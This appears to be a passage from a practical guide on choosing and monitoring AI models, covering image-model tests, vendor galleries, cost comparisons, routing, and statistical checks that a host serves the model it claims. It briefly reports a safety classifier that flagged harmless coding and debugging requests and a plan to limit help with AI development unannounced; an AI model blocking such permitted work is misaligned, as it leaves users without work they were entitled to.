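Accuracy also depends on whether a language model rewrites the prompt first. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The gain was largest on prompts that required a calculation, where the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, probably because the language model had already worked out the answer. An app that rewrites prompts may therefore give much better results than the same image model called directly through an API.

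Professional designers often disagree about which picture is better. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five designers compared pictures from four models without knowing which model made which. Their overall rankings agreed at about 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) reports 0.72 on the same kind of scale when people rated how well a picture matched its description. The pictures and raters were different, but a gap that large suggests that people agree much more easily on whether a picture follows the prompt than on which picture is better.

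Zhu and colleagues had the designers judge typography, layout, colour and other qualities separately, because one overall vote can hide the reason for a choice. A poster with the right layout but the wrong colours could get as many votes as one with the right colours but badly spaced text. None of the nine automatic judges in the study agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

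There is little direct evidence on whether votes predict success in professional work. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a test in which 13 production professionals found that the best model depended on the job. For instance, FLUX.2 Klein suited quick exploration, while Qwen Image 2 suited controlled edits. GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage over them in direct comparisons. The publisher, Everypixel, sells image tools.

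In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers saw competing sets of work for 185 tasks and chose the set they would hand to the client. This is a more useful question than which set they prefer, and a buyer can ask it about any two image models. The study's results can't tell a buyer which image model to choose, because it compares whole design systems, including its creators' own.

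### Why launch galleries look so good

A vendor that shows its best pictures may have generated many more. If each attempt produces a good picture with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts per picture shown | Model that succeeds 20% of the time | Model that succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 4 | 59% | 99% |
| 10 | 89% | Almost 100% |
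| 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |

If they made 20 attempts per picture, both vendors could fill a gallery with excellent work, although customers of the first would throw away four out of five pictures. The vendor also chooses the prompts, so it can leave out prompts that never work. A gallery shows what the model can do at its best, which may be enough for an artist who enjoys trying many versions. To judge reliability, a buyer needs to know how many attempts the vendor made and see the pictures it rejected.

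### A test with 40 prompts

A buyer can avoid this problem by generating a fixed number of pictures and grading all of them. Forty prompts from the buyer's own work, with four images for each, give 160 pictures per model. At the prices above, these cost about $34 with Sunburst and $1.60 with Muse Image. Grading the pictures takes longer than generating them and, at one minute each, would cost about $89 per model at the average wage.

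Using four images per prompt also reduces the effect of luck. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), the standard errors of two models' scores were about 1.3 and 2.4 points with one image per prompt, and half that with four. Luck matters even more for individual prompts. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 twice, its total score hardly changed, but 99 of the 801 tasks got a different score.

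Suppose a furniture shop compares two models, Alder at $0.04 an image and Linden at $0.12. It picks 20 prompts for new pictures, 10 for edits to existing photographs and 10 that place one of its products in a new scene. Before generating anything, it writes the requirements for each prompt as yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the sign say SPRING SALE?" It avoids questions like "Is it attractive?", which people will often answer differently. Each edit needs a list of what must stay the same, and each product scene needs a reference photograph.

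The shop then sends the same prompts to both models through the app or API that it plans to use, with the quality setting it is willing to pay for. It keeps all four images, including the ugly ones, records any refusals as failures, and grades everything blind. The results might look like this:

| Requirement | Pictures it applies to | Alder | Linden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything requested is there | 160 | 80% | 90% |
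| The text is correct and legible | 80 | 45% | 85% |
| No visible defects | 160 | 85% | 93% |
| The edit changed nothing else | 40 | 45% | 80% |
| The product matches the reference | 40 | 55% | 75% |
| **Usable: meets every requirement that applies** | 160 | 35% | 70% |
| Prompts with at least one usable picture | 40 prompts | 65% | 90% |
| Cost per usable image, before the time spent choosing | | $0.11 | $0.17 |
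| Cost per usable image, with ten seconds of looking | | $0.38 | $0.30 |

Alder is no longer cheaper once the shop counts the time its staff spend choosing pictures. It also produces no usable picture for 14 of the 40 prompts, compared with four prompts for Linden, and someone would have to make those pictures another way. The four pictures for each prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the shop should calculate its margin of error by prompt rather than by picture, as with leases that share a landlord's template.

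The separate rows also show what the shop could change. Alder's text is wrong more than half the time, but the shop could add the words itself in a design program. It would then run the text prompts again without the words and recalculate the share of usable pictures. If taste matters as well, the graders can also record whether they would publish each picture that passes. If that answer is kept separate, the shop can see whether a model lost because it got the brief wrong or because the staff disliked its style.

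## Deciding to switch and checking that the model stays the same

A private test gives a buyer a success rate, a cost and a response time for each model. The buyer can first rule out models that fall below the minimum quality, however cheap they are. The next steps are to compare what a finished task costs with each remaining model, rule out any that are too slow for the job, and decide whether the saving justifies the work of switching, such as rewriting prompts and retesting software.

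### Switching everything, some requests or nothing

Suppose an insurer uses a model to answer 20,000 letters a month, of which 16,000 are easy and 4,000 are hard. Each letter takes 10,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, which costs 20 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 and 5 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol at list prices. The example uses these costs with invented success rates. Staff redo every failed letter, at $3 for an easy one and $20 for a hard one.

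| | Stay with the current model | Switch everything | Send only easy letters to the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easy / hard | 97% / 85% | 96% / 70% | 96% / 85% |
| API bill | $4,000 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Redoing easy letters | $1,440 | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| Redoing hard letters | $12,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Monthly total | $17,440 | $26,920 | $15,520 |

Switching all the letters to the cheaper model cuts the API bill by 75% but raises the total cost by 54%. An insurer that required a score of 80% on hard letters would have ruled out a full switch before calculating any costs. Routing, which means sending only the easy letters to the cheaper model, saves $1,920 a month.

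That saving depends on sorting every letter correctly. Sending an easy letter to the cheaper model saves 12 cents, but sending a hard one there by mistake costs an extra $2.85, as much as 24 easy letters save. If 10% of each kind go to the wrong model, the monthly saving falls to $588, and a $6,000 migration would take ten months to pay for itself instead of three. That is a long time in a market where OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol within a week, so this insurer might reasonably keep its current setup and wait for a better offer.

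A fixed rule, such as sorting letters by form number, is the easiest router to check. A small model can sort less regular requests, but it adds a cost and makes its own mistakes. Long conversations should usually stay with one model, because switching means paying the full input price for the history, which the other model hasn't cached.

### Why the model served may not be the model tested

The budget is reliable only while the model behaves as it did in the test. Many vendors sell a dated version alongside a general name that they reassign to each new release. Even specific names can be reassigned. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that the configuration behind a dated name can also drift while the vendor considers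 the model unchanged.

Companies that host open-weight models can also store their numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. This saves memory and computing time but can make the answers worse.

Safeguards can send a request to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the older Opus 4.8 answered requests that safety classifiers flagged as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy Fable's abilities. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would tell users each time. But that figure is an average over all customers, and the classifiers initially caught most biology and chemistry requests, so a biotech company would have got Opus for much of its work. Published scores can also include answers from the fallback model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with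 the fallback to Opus switched on.

Anthropic had also planned to limit Fable's help with developing frontier language models without telling users. After researchers protested, it agreed to make those cases visible too (Fortune, 2026). Three weeks after launch, it added a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A coding test from launch week would therefore have overstated how much of the work Fable did itself in July.

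### Differences between hosts

In November 2025, Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to its own API and to other companies that host its Kimi K2 models. The requests tested tool calls, which are instructions a model sends to other software and which must follow an exact format. The table shows the share of calls in a valid format for some of the hosts in Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
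|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

If an agent makes ten calls per job and can't recover from an invalid one, it finishes less than 4% of its jobs when 72% of calls are valid, and 64% when 95.7% are. DeepInfra and AtlasCloud also rank in the opposite order on the two models, so a host's good result with one model is weak evidence of how well it will run another.

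Checking that tool calls are correctly formatted isn't enough either. When Groq hosted K2 0905, all the model's tool calls were valid, but it scored only 69.5% on a measure of whether it called tools on the same requests as it did on Moonshot's API. When Moonshot re-ran its own API, the score averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%, so chance probably doesn't explain Groq's lower score.

Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it published its test program and half of the requests, so the hosts can check the results. Some of the faults probably came from shared software rather than cost-cutting. vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to run models, scored only 76.0% with K2 0905 in the same test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends newer versions of the template that formats conversations for Kimi K2.

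Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, but that differences between hosts remained widespread. One of the six checks uses competition mathematics with very long answers to reveal memory bugs and precision loss that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. A buyer who can't run the full set can at least include some of their longest tasks when testing a host.

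### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Bugs in a vendor's own API can also make a model's answers worse, as three did for some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A server misconfiguration corrupted some output from Sonnet 4 and two Opus models, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that one of the Sonnet 4 bugs lasted about a month, from 5 August to 4 September.

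In spring 2026, the trouble was in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and not in the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster, but users found it less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, then on every later turn because of a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive |
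| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one coding test |

Anthropic had tested the short-answer instruction for weeks without seeing a decline, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests. The deletion bug also got past code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. A private test set has a better chance of catching such faults if it runs through the same tool the buyer's staff use.

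### Statistical tests for a changed model

Researchers have developed cheap tests for changes at an endpoint, the address where a company serves a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for up to about four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps.

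They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The causes are unknown because two hosts declined to give details and two other companies didn't reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached on OpenRouter reported the probabilities needed for the checks.

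A later method needs only the text of the reply. It looks for short prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two first tokens. The chance of the first one is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / temperature))

The gap is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens. If a small update moves the gap from 0 to 0.01, P rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, P rises to 99.995%, so one of the two answers almost never appears.

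In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used up to five such prompts per endpoint to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints changed, including Together's redirected Mistral model. New hardware can also shift the probabilities, so a change detected by either method doesn't show that the answers got worse, but it is a reason to rerun the private test set.

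A buyer may also suspect that a host secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running the advertised model locally and measuring how improbable each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer's surprise is the sum of the negative logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than about five to eight of these in 200, depending on the model and settings.

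Mei and colleagues' test passed all 26 ordinary endpoints, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When they replaced 10% of a model's answers with another model's, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It was weakest when the other model was the previous release of the same model, which it almost never detected in one setup. It also failed to detect 4-bit versions on short answers. Each audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges, but the method requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on GPT or Claude.

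A host can pass Mei and colleagues' test and still give worse answers than the original model, because they designed the test to tolerate many ordinary differences in how companies run a model. They also didn't count 4-bit endpoints among the 26. These choices may explain why their result seems to conflict with an earlier study by Gao and colleagues. That study found that a third of Llama endpoints deviated from the published weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026).

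### Has the model really got worse?

Users' complaints were justified in both of Anthropic's episodes. Willison (2026) wrote that two months of complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not the cause. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose. Outsiders can't verify that, but the faults it described would explain the symptoms. Anthropic did, however, deliberately lower the default effort to reduce delays.

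People would complain that a model had got worse even if it hadn't changed. Suppose 100,000 people each get 20 answers in a week, and 10% of answers are bad. By chance, about 1,100 people will get at least six bad answers, and some of them will say online that the model has declined. People also give a model harder jobs once it has done the easy ones well, then blame it when it fails more often.

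Saved answers help a team tell whether the model has got worse or their expectations have risen. The team can resend some of its prompts from launch week with the same settings, then have a colleague compare the old and new answers without knowing their dates. If the new answers are as good, the team's tasks or standards have probably changed.

Scores on a regular test set also vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, a weekly run will score 71 or lower about once a year even if nothing has changed. Two such scores in a row would happen by chance only about once in 50 years, so the team should repeat the run before acting on a low score.

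But a fault that affects only some requests is easy to miss. If it halves the success rate on 16% of requests, the overall rate falls from 80% to 73.6%, and a single weekly run has only about a one-in-three chance of scoring 71 or lower. Combining several weeks' results makes such a fault easier to detect, but checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a statistic that accounts for repeated checks, so evidence can build up from one check to the next.

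### A routine after switching

Before switching, the buyer can send the new model copies of live requests while customers still get the old model's answers. This costs extra for a few days but may reveal kinds of input that the private test missed. If the model runs an agent that sends emails or changes records, the new version needs dummy tools during this trial, or both versions will carry out the same actions. The buyer can then move 5% of the real work to the new model, and more if the results hold up.

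The buyer should choose a dated version where the vendor offers one and set the reasoning effort explicitly, so that a new default can't change it. With an open-weight model, they should also stick to one host and ask what numerical precision it uses. They can rerun a small part of the private test set every week, at varying times of day because some faults come and go.

For each request, the software should log which model answered, the number of new, cached and output tokens, the response time, and any retries. This log can reveal faults that don't look like errors. For example, the deletion bug in Claude Code also stopped requests from using the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The software should also log refusals separately. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the API reports a declined request as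 a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so a program that counts only errors would miss it.

BoundaryML (2025), a company that makes tools for AI developers, advises that if quality drops, developers should go back to the previous setup immediately and investigate later. That is possible only if the old prompts still work and someone can change the model without rebuilding the software. The same preparation helps if a model becomes unavailable. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, new US export controls led Anthropic to suspend it for all users, and it didn't return until 1 July. A company with a tested setup for Opus 4.8, which the controls didn't cover, could have kept working. Vendors eventually retire old models, so the fallback needs regular tests. For important work, a second fallback from another vendor is worth having.
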